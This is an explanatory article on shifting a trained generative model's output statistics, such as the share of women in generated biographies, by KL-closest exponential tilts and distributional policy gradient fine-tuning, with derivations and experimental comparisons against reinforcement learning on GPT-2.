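# Changing the output statistics of a trained generative model while keeping its capabilities

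## What it means to control a model's aggregate behaviour

A generative model is a computer program, trained on a large body of examples, that produces new items of the same sort, such as texts, images or protein structures. It draws each item at random, with some more probable than others, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different items. Mathematically, the model is a probability distribution over everything it could produce, so it has statistics, as a population does. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 further training on Wikipedia biographies and found that 7.4% of the biographies it then generated were about women. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) studied children's stories generated by Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and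 found that the lawyer was a woman in 18% of those that began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer". In 2024, 41% of attorneys in the United States were women.

None of these texts is faulty on its own. Smith and colleagues print a lawyer story from before their correction, about a man called Ben, and one from after it, about a man called Sam. A reader could not tell from those two stories that anything had changed. Detecting the change requires counting outputs across a large sample. With 50 stories, a share of 18% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about five percentage points. It falls below one point with the 2,048 stories per profession that Smith and colleagues sampled. Rare outputs require far larger samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 samples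 or more.

Newer models have skews of this kind too, though not always in the same direction. For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) collected 23,800 short stories about talking animals from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A feminine animal appeared in 2.2% of the stories and a masculine one in 40.6%. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story and the full name of a main character with a given occupation. The skew was in the opposite direction, with women making up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations and men in only five. The lawyers that a model produced were often mostly women. Across all the occupations, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, one of the ten models, produced fewer men than either labour statistics or human stereotypes would predict. So a figure such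 as 18% describes a model together with a prompt, because a different request to much the same model can reverse the skew.

### Features, prevalence and two kinds of constraint

A feature is any number that a program can compute from one output, such as the length of a text, a classifier's score for its tone, or 1 if the text mentions a woman and 0 if it does not. A feature's expected value is its average over everything the model might produce, weighted by probability. For a yes-or-no feature, this is the share of outputs that have the property. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023), in *disco*, a paper on a software library for this kind of control, call this share the feature's prevalence.

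Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model that should produce only texts about sport, half of which mention a woman. Let φ₁(x) be 1 if text x is about sport and φ₂(x) be 1 if x mentions a woman, and let each be 0 otherwise. With E for the expected value, the two demands are:

E[φ₁(x)] = 1.0  and  E[φ₂(x)] = 0.5

The two demands have the same form, but a single text can violate only the first. Since φ₁ can never exceed 1, its average reaches 1 only if every text that the model could produce is about sport, so one text about cooking breaks the rule. This is a pointwise constraint. The demand on φ₂ is a distributional constraint. Any text, with or without a woman, can come from a distribution that meets the 50% exactly.

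Checking texts one at a time and discarding those that break the rule can ensure that all of them are about sport. It can't ensure that half of them mention a woman, because no single text breaks that rule, and discarding every text without a woman raises the share to 100%. Khalifa and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores outputs individually, so a reward for mentioning a woman does nothing to keep the share at half.

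Work on the harms of language models uses the same division. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, separate instance harms, which a single output can cause, from distributional harms, which exist only in aggregate. The sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but a model may do harm over many outputs if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context doesn't specify a gender. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a story generator whose villains are always men. Good behaviour in each reply does not guarantee good behaviour in aggregate. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, notes that a model can always obey a rule against stereotypes and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable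 scientists. It also cites earlier work in which reducing toxic outputs made distributional harms worse.

A distributional constraint controls only what its feature measures, so a model can meet it in unintended ways. Suppose the feature is +1 for a female lawyer, −1 for a male one and 0 where the story gives no clue, and the target average is 0. A model meets this target if it produces women and men equally often, but also if it never indicates the lawyer's gender. The animal stories suggest that the second outcome could happen, since the models used a neutral pronoun or none at all in 57% of them. Finkley and colleagues argue that models which prioritise neutrality may unintentionally help to erase marginalised identities. Someone also has to choose the target, because the methods don't determine whether the share of women among fictional lawyers should be 41%, 50% or something else.

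### Changing a model without training a new one

One could try to get a different prevalence by training a new model on different data. That is very expensive, and the new model would differ from the old one in countless other ways. The cheaper options all start from the finished model. The trained model as it stands before the intervention is the base model, and it serves as the yardstick for what the intervention should preserve. (In the biography experiment the base model is GPT-2 after its training on biographies, not GPT-2 as OpenAI released it.)

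Fine-tuning briefly continues training with a new objective, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output probabilities. A low-rank adapter does this by training far fewer weights. The method of *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices, and trains only the thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, whereas two 4,096 by 32 matrices have about 262,000 between them. Smith and colleagues trained 110 million adapter weights on top of Gemma's nine billion, which took six hours on one H100 graphics processor. Adapters did as well as full fine-tuning or better on the models that the LoRA paper tested, so they can evidently change a model's behaviour a lot.

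Sampling at generation time selects among a model's outputs without changing its weights. For example, 7.4% of the biography model's outputs are about women. If we keep every biography of a woman and each biography of a man with probability 8%, about half of the biographies we keep will be about women. Random selection achieves what the inspector could not, because it can keep one text and discard an identical one. However, it discards about 85% of everything the model generates, and the filtering must be repeated with every use, while fine-tuning is done once.

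### Measuring the distance from the base model

Researchers in this field mostly measure how far an intervention has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outputs it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under p than under q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

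The order of the two distributions matters. Treat each biography as having just two possible outcomes, woman or man, and let an intervention raise the share of women from 7.4% to 50%:

D(new ‖ base) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.65 nats

D(base ‖ new) = 0.074 · ln(0.074/0.5) + 0.926 · ln(0.926/0.5) ≈ 0.43 nats

The gap becomes infinite when a model stops producing something altogether. Suppose the new model generates no biographies of women. Then D(new ‖ base) is only ln(1/0.926), or about 0.08 nats, because it averages over the new model's outputs, which don't include the missing texts. D(base ‖ new) is infinite, because the base model still produces texts that the new model cannot. D(new ‖ base) therefore heavily penalises outputs that the base model would hardly ever have produced but penalises omissions only lightly, while D(base ‖ new) penalises omissions heavily.

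The divergence is usually called "reverse KL" when it averages over the outputs of the model in training, and "forward KL" when it averages over a fixed reference distribution, which may be the base model or the target. According to the documentation of Naver's *disco* library, when training minimises the divergence, forward KL tends to keep more diversity, while reverse KL tends to satisfy the stated preferences more fully.

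Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so published figures are estimates from samples. Smith and colleagues add the two directions to get a "symmetrised" KL. They estimate both from stories by the fine-tuned model, reweighting those stories to represent the base model's for the forward direction. Such estimates call for some caution because if the fine-tuned model has almost stopped producing some kind of story, that kind will probably be missing from the sample, and reweighting cannot recover it.

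### Three meanings of preserved capability

Researchers take these measurements because they worry about catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of how to evaluate forgetting, traces the research back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Kruszewski and colleagues nearly equate avoiding forgetting with staying close to the base model in KL divergence. They say their target distribution avoids catastrophic forgetting because, of all the distributions that meet the constraints, it is the nearest to the base model. But for a model that answers prompts, researchers compute the divergence on its answers to particular prompts. Whether a small divergence on those prompts goes with intact abilities elsewhere has to be tested.

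The claim that a model's capabilities are intact can mean at least three things. One is that its outputs on the controlled task still resemble the base model's, apart from the feature being controlled. For example, stories about lawyers are as simple and coherent as before, but more of the lawyers are women. KL divergence on the story prompts is direct evidence about this, but it doesn't show whether the model can still do algebra.

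Keeping a model's capabilities may mean that its scores on unrelated tasks have not dropped. However, according to *CapTrack*, most earlier studies tested only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in use. Average scores also hide losses that are offset by gains. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then loses ten of those and gains ten others, it still scores 70. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it, and counts the gains separately.

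Keeping a model's capabilities may also mean that it can still produce an equally wide range of distinct good outputs. This failed when Khalifa and colleagues tried to generate texts that a classifier would rate as very positive. One of the reinforcement-learning methods they used for comparison produced the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples. Each sample is fluent and meets the constraint, so a judge who saw them one at a time would find no fault. They therefore also report Self-BLEU, which measures how much the samples in a set repeat one another's wording. A question-answering test could easily miss the problem, since it needs only one good answer per question.

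KL divergence does detect a collapse as extreme as that one, but it cannot distinguish a milder narrowing from a legitimate change. If a model stops producing half of the base model's outputs, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in their old proportions, its reverse KL divergence from the base model is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50%, without changing anything else about the texts, gives a similar divergence of 0.65 nats.

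### Two ways to fail

An intervention can miss its target, as when Khalifa and colleagues aimed for 50% women in the biographies and reached about 36%. It can also damage something else. When Smith and colleagues evened out the species in an image model's pictures of wild animals, about 8% of the pictures came to show animals from outside the wildlife class. Avoiding only one of these failures is easy. Leaving the base model alone damages nothing, and a program that only picks between two stock biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, with equal probability will produce the woman's exactly 50% of the time on average.

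## The target: the closest distribution that meets the constraint

The program with two stock biographies meets the 50% constraint, and so does every other distribution in which half of the texts are about women. To choose among them, researchers also require the new distribution to be as close as possible to the base model. Let a(x) be the probability of text x under the base model, let φ₁ to φₖ be the features, and let μ₁ to μₖ be the averages they should have. Khalifa and colleagues look for the distribution p that minimises the KL divergence D(p ‖ a), subject to Σₓ p(x) · φᵢ(x) = μᵢ for every i. Smith and colleagues pose the same problem, and say they chose KL divergence from many possible measures of distance because it is tractable for several kinds of generative model. The choice is therefore partly practical, and another measure could lead to a different target.

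With the two distributions in this order, D(p ‖ a) is infinite if p gives any probability to a text that the base model could never produce. The solution can therefore only reweight texts that the base model can already produce.

### Deriving the solution

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding a term for each constraint, multiplied by an unknown number. Besides the k demands on the features, the probabilities must sum to 1, which brings in one more multiplier, γ:

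L = Σₓ p(x) ln( p(x)/a(x) ) − Σᵢ λᵢ ( Σₓ p(x)φᵢ(x) − μᵢ ) − γ ( Σₓ p(x) − 1 )

Now treat the probability of each text as a separate variable. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(x) is zero:

ln( p(x)/a(x) ) + 1 − λ·φ(x) − γ = 0

Here λ·φ(x) is short for λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x). The terms 1 and γ are the same for every text, so they only contribute a constant factor, and solving for p(x) gives

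p(x) = a(x) · exp( λ·φ(x) ) / Z,  with  Z = Σₓ a(x) · exp( λ·φ(x) )

where exp(y) means e raised to the power y. This is an exponential tilt of the base model. Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the λs must take whatever values give the features their required averages. KL divergence is convex in p, so this point is a minimum and not a maximum or a saddle.

Khalifa and colleagues present their problem as a generalisation of the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. In Jaynes's case the base distribution is uniform, so minimising the divergence from it is the same as maximising entropy, which gives the least specific distribution with the given averages. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated the general problem as projecting a distribution onto a convex set of distributions,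 without using Lagrange multipliers. Smith and colleagues point out that molecular simulators use similar tilts to make the averages in a simulation agree with laboratory measurements. Khalifa and colleagues added the use of the tilted distribution as a target for fine-tuning a pretrained language model. While finishing their paper, they discovered a partial forerunner, a 2001 article by Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu on exponential models of whole sentences, which did not use neural networks.

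### The Pythagorean identity

Let c be any distribution that meets the constraints, good or bad. Then

D(c ‖ a) = D(c ‖ p) + D(p ‖ a)

The proof starts from the difference D(c ‖ a) − D(c ‖ p), which is the average of ln( p(x)/a(x) ) over texts drawn from c. By the formula for p, that logarithm is λ·φ(x) − ln Z, so its average is λ·μ − ln Z for every c that meets the constraints. Since p also meets them and D(p ‖ p) = 0, the difference is D(p ‖ a) for every such c.

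The identity resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance and a right angle at p. It implies that p is the only closest distribution, because D(c ‖ p) is positive unless c equals p. It also splits the divergence of any successful intervention into D(p ‖ a), the minimum needed to meet the constraint, and D(c ‖ p), the excess. If a fine-tuned model produces exactly 50% women and lies 3 nats from the base model, and the target lies 0.65 nats from the base model, then 2.35 nats of the change were not needed to meet the constraint. The calculation works only for a model that meets the constraint exactly, which fine-tuned models rarely do.

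### Pointwise constraints as a limiting case

No finite λ can bring the share of sports texts to 100%, because the tilt leaves every other text with some probability, however small. But as λ grows, the other texts' share shrinks towards zero. In the limit

p(x) ∝ a(x) · b(x)

where b(x) is 1 if the text meets all the pointwise constraints and 0 if it doesn't, and ∝ means "proportional to". This is the distribution that results from sampling the base model and discarding every text that breaks a rule. Its divergence from the base model is the logarithm of 1 over the share that passes. About 17.5% of the biographies in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment were about sport, so a model that produced only sports biographies, and was otherwise unchanged, would lie ln(1/0.175), or 1.74 nats, away. For a mixture of pointwise and distributional constraints, they found that large finite λs gave a good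 enough approximation.

A target can be close to the base model and still be hard for a network to learn. Khalifa and colleagues give the extreme example of a constraint based on a hash, a computation that turns a text into an apparently random number. Suppose the number must be even. About half of all texts pass, so the target is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base model. Yet the network would have to choose each word so that the hash of the finished text came out even. The target is the closest of all possible distributions that meet the constraint, but a network with a given design can represent only some distributions, and training algorithms only approximate the target.

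### From 7.4% to 50%

For one yes-or-no feature the λ has a closed form, which Smith and colleagues derive. If the feature has prevalence b under the base model and should have prevalence t, then

λ = ln( t(1 − b) / ((1 − t)b) )

For the biographies, b is 0.074 and t is 0.5, so λ = ln(0.926/0.074) = ln(12.5) = 2.53. The tilt multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman by 12.5 and leaves the others unchanged, so the total becomes Z = 0.926 + 0.074 × 12.5 = 1.85. Dividing by Z makes each biography of a woman 6.76 times as probable as before and each biography of a man 0.54 times as probable. The divergence D(p ‖ a) over the full distribution of texts is 0.647 nats, the same as in the earlier calculation with only two possible outcomes, because the probability ratio p(x)/a(x) takes only two values. By the Pythagorean identity, no model with exactly 50% women can be closer to the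 base model.

Take any two texts x and y with the same feature value. The tilt multiplies both by the same factor, so

p(x) / p(y) = a(x) / a(y)

The target exactly preserves the base model's relative probabilities within each group. If one biography of a woman was three times as probable as another, it still is. Among the biographies of women, the proportions of swimmers, long texts and ungrammatical sentences stay the same, and the same holds among those of men. Any stereotypes within each group also remain. If most women in the base model's biographies are actresses, the target contains more women but the same proportion of actresses among them.

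The feature defines the groups, which may differ from those a reader would recognise. Khalifa and colleagues classified each biography by the percentage of its pronouns that were female. A man's biography that is mostly about his mother could therefore count as female and become 6.76 times as probable.

For the lawyer stories, whose feature values are +1, −1 and 0, the closest distribution reaches an average of 0 by balancing the stories about women and men rather than by hiding the lawyer's gender. Suppose 18% of the base model's stories were about women, 72% were about men and 10% were unclear (the last two figures are invented). Then λ is ½ · ln(72/18) = 0.69, which doubles the weight of the women's stories, halves that of the men's and leaves that of the unclear ones unchanged. After rescaling, women and men each have 43.9% of the stories, and the unclear share rises only from 10% to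 12.2%.

### What changes without anyone asking for it

Although nothing changes within the groups, overall shares can change a good deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that sport is the subject of 20% of the men's biographies and 10% of the women's. Its overall share is 0.926 × 20% + 0.074 × 10% = 19.3% under the base model and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% under the target. The constraint doesn't involve sport, but sport's share falls because men's biographies are more often about sport and now make up a smaller part of the total. For any other property, the shift equals the change in the share of women times the property's rate among women minus its rate among men, here 0.426 × (10% − 20%) = −4.3 percentage points.

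Someone who wants the share of athletes to stay put can make that a second constraint. One of Khalifa and colleagues' experiments has such a constraint in effect, since it sets business biographies at 10% when the base model already produces 10.9%. For the invented figures the results are:

| | Base model | 50% women | 50% women, sport held at 19.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport among women | 10% | 10% | 13.1% |
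| Sport among men | 20% | 20% | 25.4% |
| Sport overall | 19.3% | 15% | 19.3% |
| Divergence from base model (nats) | 0 | 0.647 | 0.654 |

Holding the overall share constant means raising the rate of sport within both groups. One can keep the overall share or the composition of each group, but not both, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Holding the share constant adds only about 0.007 nats of divergence. Khalifa and colleagues also show that one can add constraints in this way without starting again from the base model, because projecting the first target onto the distributions that meet both constraints gives the same result as projecting the base model onto them directly.

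We can hold constant only the properties we have thought to measure. Any other property that differs between the groups will shift, including the average quality of the texts. Suppose 90% of the men's biographies are coherent but only 70% of the women's are, perhaps because the training data contained few biographies of women. The overall share of coherent texts then falls from 88.5% to 80%, even though the distribution of texts within each group is unchanged.

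### Estimating λ from samples

With one yes-or-no feature, λ follows from the base model's prevalence. With several features there is usually no closed formula, and nobody can sum over all possible texts to compute the averages. Khalifa and colleagues use self-normalised importance sampling, a way of estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. It relies on the fact that an average under p is a ratio of two averages under the base model:

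average of φ under p = (average of exp(λ·φ)·φ under a) / (average of exp(λ·φ) under a)

The denominator is Z, so the method needs no separate calculation of it. The procedure is as follows.

1. Draw N texts from the base model (they used 20,000) and compute the features of each.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each text xⱼ the weight wⱼ = exp( λ·φ(xⱼ) ).
3. Estimate the features' averages under the tilt as Σⱼ wⱼφ(xⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ.
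4. Adjust λ to bring the estimate closer to the desired averages, and repeat from step 2 with the same texts.

Of 20,000 sampled biographies, about 1,480 would be of women. Their weighted share is 7.4% at λ = 0, 18% at λ = 1, 37% at λ = 2 and 50% at λ = 2.53. Chance variation in the sample gives λ a standard error of about 0.03, which would change the resulting prevalence by less than one percentage point.

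Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ once the squared gap between the estimated and desired averages fell below 0.01. For a single prevalence, this allows a gap of up to ten percentage points, so the search could end at λ = 2.12, which corresponds to 40% women instead of the desired 50%. Their fine-tuned model reached about 36%, so some of the shortfall may have been in the target distribution before training began.

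Smith and colleagues find λ by maximising

λ·μ − ln( (1/N) Σⱼ exp( λ·φ(xⱼ) ) )

The derivative of this expression is the desired average minus the weighted average from step 3, so its maximum is exactly where the two averages are equal. The expression is concave, so standard solvers can reliably find the maximum if one exists.

Sometimes no value of λ meets the constraint. The word "vampire" appears in roughly one in 10,000 of GPT-2's short samples, so a set of 20,000 samples contains two instances on average, and about one set in seven contains none. The weighted share of vampire texts is then zero whatever the value of λ. With a handful of instances, a solution exists but is unreliable. If the aim is 50% and the set happens to contain four instances instead of two, λ comes out too low by ln 2, and the true prevalence under the tilt is 33%. If it contains one, the prevalence is 67%. Other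 properties of the vampire half of the target, such as text length, are also estimated from those few instances.

A target may also be impossible for any distribution to meet, such as 70% women and 60% men when no text counts as both. Smith and colleagues give the general condition for the estimate to exist, which is that the desired averages must lie inside the convex hull of the sampled feature values, the set of all their weighted averages. Estimation therefore fails if the sample contains none of the texts needed to reach the target, even if the base model can produce them. Redundant features are a milder problem. If two features always have the same value, only the sum of their λs matters, so infinitely many pairs of λs give the same target distribution.

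The condition becomes much harder to meet with many constraints at once. Suppose 100 independent yes-or-no features each have a prevalence of 50%, and the aim is to raise them all to 80%. A weighted average of samples can reach 80% on every feature only if at least one sample has 80 or more of the features, and the chance of that is about one in two billion per sample. No single constraint is extreme, and the target distribution exists, but a sample of 100,000 texts would almost certainly be too small to estimate it. In simulations of this kind, Smith and colleagues found that the estimation usually failed beyond about 30 constraints. With a protein model and 2,500 samples, they had to cut the number of constraints from 99 to 15.

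### How far a score can fall

Suppose that a test gives every output a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. How much can the average score change if one knows only the KL divergence? The link is the total variation distance,

TV(p, a) = ½ Σₓ | p(x) − a(x) |

which is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that p and a give to any set of outputs. No average score between 0 and 1 can change by more than this. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

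change in average score ≤ TV(p, a) ≤ √( D(p ‖ a) / 2 )

For the biographies, the bound on the total variation distance is √(0.647/2) = 0.57. The actual distance is 0.426, since that much probability moves from men's biographies to women's. A score that was 1 for every man's biography and 0 for every woman's would fall by the full 0.426, from 0.926 to 0.5. Tests of ability are unlikely to correlate so perfectly with gender, and in the example of the coherent texts the drop was 8.5 points. But the bound from the divergence alone would allow a model's score to fall from 90% to 33%.

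Because of the square root, the guarantee is weak unless the divergence is very small. A divergence of 0.0002 nats limits the change to one percentage point, and 0.02 nats limits it to ten. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 100 points, which every possible change satisfies.

Researchers often report larger values than these. For Gemma's stories, Smith and colleagues give a symmetrised KL (the sum of the divergences in both directions) below 1.7 nats, even for the model with the weakest penalty on divergence. They note that this is less than 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word), but the bound on a whole story's score depends on the total. The smaller of the two divergences is below 0.85 nats, so the average score on these stories could have changed by as much as 65 points. Such a large change probably didn't happen, because Smith and colleagues saw no loss of quality in example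 stories, but the KL divergence alone doesn't rule it out.

Abilities that depend on several outputs are even less protected. The divergences of independent samples add up, so the total divergence from the base model is ten times as large for ten outputs as for one. At 0.02 nats per output, the limit for a score that depends on ten outputs, such as a measure of their variety, is 32 points, compared with ten points for a score that depends on one.

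This applies only to the prompts on which the divergence is measured. A model has a separate output distribution for each prompt, and the target for "Once upon a time there was a lawyer" changes only the distribution for that prompt. The ideal solution leaves the base model's distribution of answers to algebra questions unchanged. Fine-tuning can't isolate prompts this way because they all share the same weights, and a small divergence on the stories doesn't limit how much the algebra answers can change.

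## Fine-tuning towards the target with distributional policy gradients

So far the target distribution is only a formula. Its numerator,

P(x) = a(x) · exp( λ·φ(x) ),

is easy to compute for any finished text: run the base model over the text to get a(x), compute the features and multiply. Khalifa and colleagues call P an energy-based model, the usual name for a function that scores every text without the scores having to add up to 1. The ratio of two scores shows how many times more probable one text is than another under the target. The probability itself is P(x)/Z, and Z is a sum over all possible texts.

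Knowing Z exactly would not be enough to generate texts from the formula, because a language model writes one token at a time and P scores only finished texts. Let T be the average of exp(λ·φ) over the base model's possible completions of an unfinished text. The target's probability for the next token is the base model's probability multiplied by the ratio of T after that token to T before it. Suppose the base model would complete a certain opening as a biography of a woman 7.4% of the time, so that T is 1.85. If the next word is "actress", that share might rise to 99% and T to 12.4, so the target makes "actress" 6.7 times as probable as the base model does. Computing this ratio exactly would require averaging over every possible completion, for every candidate token, at every step.

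Filtering the base model's output gives exact samples, but if the required word occurs in only one text in 10,000, it discards the other 9,999. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which builds up samples through a long series of random changes, also works in the limit, but Khalifa and colleagues object that it can be extremely slow and that it is hard to tell when it has run long enough. They instead train a model whose ordinary output approximates the target, using an adapted version of distributional policy gradients (DPG), an algorithm Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman published in 2019.

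### Deriving the gradient

Let π be the model in training, which begins as a copy of the base model. DPG minimises D(p ‖ π), the divergence that averages over texts from the target p. This equals

D(p ‖ π) = −Σₓ p(x) ln π(x) + Σₓ p(x) ln p(x)

The second sum doesn't depend on π, so only the first one matters. It is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models, except that the texts come from p instead of a training set. The divergence in this direction is large when π gives very low probability to texts that are likely under p, so a model that repeats one perfect sentence does very badly.

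Write ∇ for the derivative with respect to the model's weights. The direction that reduces the cross-entropy fastest is

Σₓ p(x) ∇ln π(x)

This is an average over texts from p, which nobody can sample cheaply. But it can be rewritten as an average over texts from any other distribution q, called the proposal, by multiplying and dividing by q(x):

Σₓ q(x) · ( p(x)/q(x) ) · ∇ln π(x) = (1/Z) · average over q of ( P(x)/q(x) ) · ∇ln π(x)

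The proposal must be able to produce every text that the target can. We can compute every factor inside the average, and the unknown Z is outside it. Since 1/Z is the same for all texts, it only changes the size of the step, so we can include it in the learning rate.

### The training loop

The version that Khalifa and colleagues used, KL-adaptive DPG, runs as follows.

1. Set both the model π and the proposal q to the base model.
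2. Sample a batch of texts from q (they used 2,048 at a time).
3. Give each text the weight P(x)/q(x), and adjust π to make each text more probable in proportion to its weight.
4. After 20,480 samples, estimate how far π and q each are from the target. If π is closer, replace q with a copy of π.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The algorithm uses Z to compute the divergences in step 4, and estimates it by averaging the weights of texts sampled from q. Z is constant during training, so the algorithm can average its estimates over all samples drawn so far.

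In the biography example, which is a mild case, the first batches contain biographies of women with weight 12.5 and biographies of men with weight 1. Under the rule that every text must contain the word "vampire", a text has weight 1 if it contains the word and 0 otherwise. Fewer than one batch in five contains a text with the word, so most batches provide no training signal.

Replacing the proposal solves this, because the new proposal produces the word more often, but it also makes the weights vary in another way. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the base model gives each token of a 40-token text 1.1 times the probability that the proposal does, the text's weight is 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45. A few such texts can dominate a batch, and the computed gradient then depends largely on which texts are in the batch.

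Khalifa and colleagues tested the adaptive step on the words "US", "Paris" and "vampire", with three runs for each. Training with a fixed proposal was much slower, and the gap was larger for rarer words. Using total variation distance instead of KL divergence to compare the model with the proposal made little difference.

### Subtracting Z

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) improved the method further in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models with no Catastrophic Forgetting*. They borrowed the baseline from reinforcement learning, which is a number that the algorithm subtracts from every reward.

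Take the simple case in which the model is its own proposal, so that the weights are P(x)/π(x). None of them is negative, so each update tries to make every text in the batch more probable, including texts that the model already produces too often. Those texts become rarer only because others get a stronger push. Korbak and colleagues subtract Z from each weight:

P(x)/π(x) − Z = Z · ( p(x)/π(x) − 1 )

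Subtracting Z leaves the weight positive for texts the model produces too rarely and makes it negative for those it produces too often. In the first batch of biographies, Z is 1.85, so the weight of a woman's biography falls from 12.5 to 10.65 and that of a man's from 1 to −0.85.

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities π(x) always add up to 1, so

Σₓ π(x) ∇ln π(x) = Σₓ ∇π(x) = ∇1 = 0

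and Z times zero is still zero. The argument holds for any constant, so an imprecise estimate of Z adds no bias either. The choice of Z matters most near the end of training. If the model has reached the target, every weight P(x)/π(x) equals Z. Without the subtraction, each batch still pushes the model in some random direction, and the pushes cancel only on average. With it, every update is exactly zero. When the texts come from a separate proposal q, the amount to subtract is Z·π(x)/q(x), by the same reasoning.

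Korbak and colleagues found that using Z as the baseline lowered the variance of the gradient, although they note that Z is not the constant that minimises it. The benefit was clearest with small batches. With 256 texts per batch, a model trained with the baseline used the word "amazing" in half of its texts after one million samples, while a model trained without it never reached that rate. With 2,048 texts per batch, the model with the baseline needed four million samples to reach the same rate.

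On all ten tasks, the version with the baseline ended closer to the base model, and on seven it also met the constraint more fully. Some of these gains are tiny, such as 60% positive texts instead of 59%, and Korbak and colleagues reported no error bars. On the politics task, the version with the baseline diverged less from the base model (1.35 nats instead of 2.49) but also produced fewer texts about politics (49% instead of 58%), so it may have stayed closer partly because it met the constraint less fully.

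They also claim a smaller divergence from the target on all ten tasks, but their table shows an increase from 0.24 to 0.87 nats on the task where all biographies should be about sport and half of them about women. The figures for that task are doubtful anyway. The table lists the unmodified base model as only 0.20 nats from the target, but only about a fifth of that model's biographies are about sport, so the divergence must be at least 1.6 nats.

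### Comparison with reinforcement learning on GPT-2

The original experiments date from 2020 and used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, about one-eightieth the size of the Gemma model in the lawyer stories. The texts were at most 40 tokens long. Khalifa and colleagues set 17 pointwise tasks. Nine required a particular word, whose frequencies ranged from 0.7% for "US" to 0.006% for "amusing". Four required at least one word from a topical list, such as kitchen or fantasy words, and four required text that a classifier would give a certain label, such as "very positive" or "clickbait".

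They compared DPG with three reinforcement learning methods. The first was REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which they used to maximise the share of texts that met the constraint. The second was REINFORCE with P(x) as the reward. The third was proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a penalty for divergence from GPT-2, as Ziegler and colleagues had used it in 2019.

REINFORCE, whose objective does not refer to GPT-2, met the constraints early in training but degraded the texts, many of which just repeated a few words. When Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on six tasks, the REINFORCE models ended between 65 and 117 nats from the base model. The variant with P(x) as reward wrote the sentence about supporting journalism 10,000 times, and it lost nearly all variety in most of the other tasks too. This variant maximises the average of P(x), which is highest when the model always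 produces the text with the highest score. DPG uses the same P but trains the model to produce each text as often as it occurs under the target distribution.

PPO with the penalty did better, and averaged over the 17 tasks it met the constraints slightly more often than DPG. But its training was much less stable, and in five tasks its texts lacked variety. On the "very positive" task, two sentences made up about 80% of the 10,000 samples: that same sentence about journalism appeared 4,418 times, and an advertisement for a newspaper subscription appeared 3,560 times. DPG stayed closest to GPT-2 and to the target and had the most varied output overall, but the average share of its texts that met the constraint stayed below 100%.

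The comparison depends partly on the PPO method's target divergence from GPT-2. Khalifa and colleagues set it to 6 nats, and Korbak and colleagues kept that value. In their six tasks, the PPO models ended between 5.88 and 6.03 nats from GPT-2 whatever the constraint was. For positive texts, which are 17% of GPT-2's output, the target distribution is only ln(1/0.17), or 1.77 nats, away. The PPO model produced 98% positive texts at a distance of 5.98 nats, so most of its change was unnecessary. A lower setting might have left its output more varied.

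On this task, DPG also moved further from GPT-2 than it needed to. It reached 59% positive texts at 1.89 nats from GPT-2, while a model that only shifted the balance between positive and other texts could have reached 59% at 0.44 nats. DPG's model ended up about as far from GPT-2 as the target is, but it did not match the target.

### Distributional and mixed constraints

The reinforcement-learning methods drop out of the remaining experiments, because their rewards cannot express a share such as 50%. Khalifa and colleagues used DPG alone to change the make-up of the Wikipedia-style biographies:

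| Experiment | Feature | Desired | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four constraints together | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Mixed, sports | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Mixed, art | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
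| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
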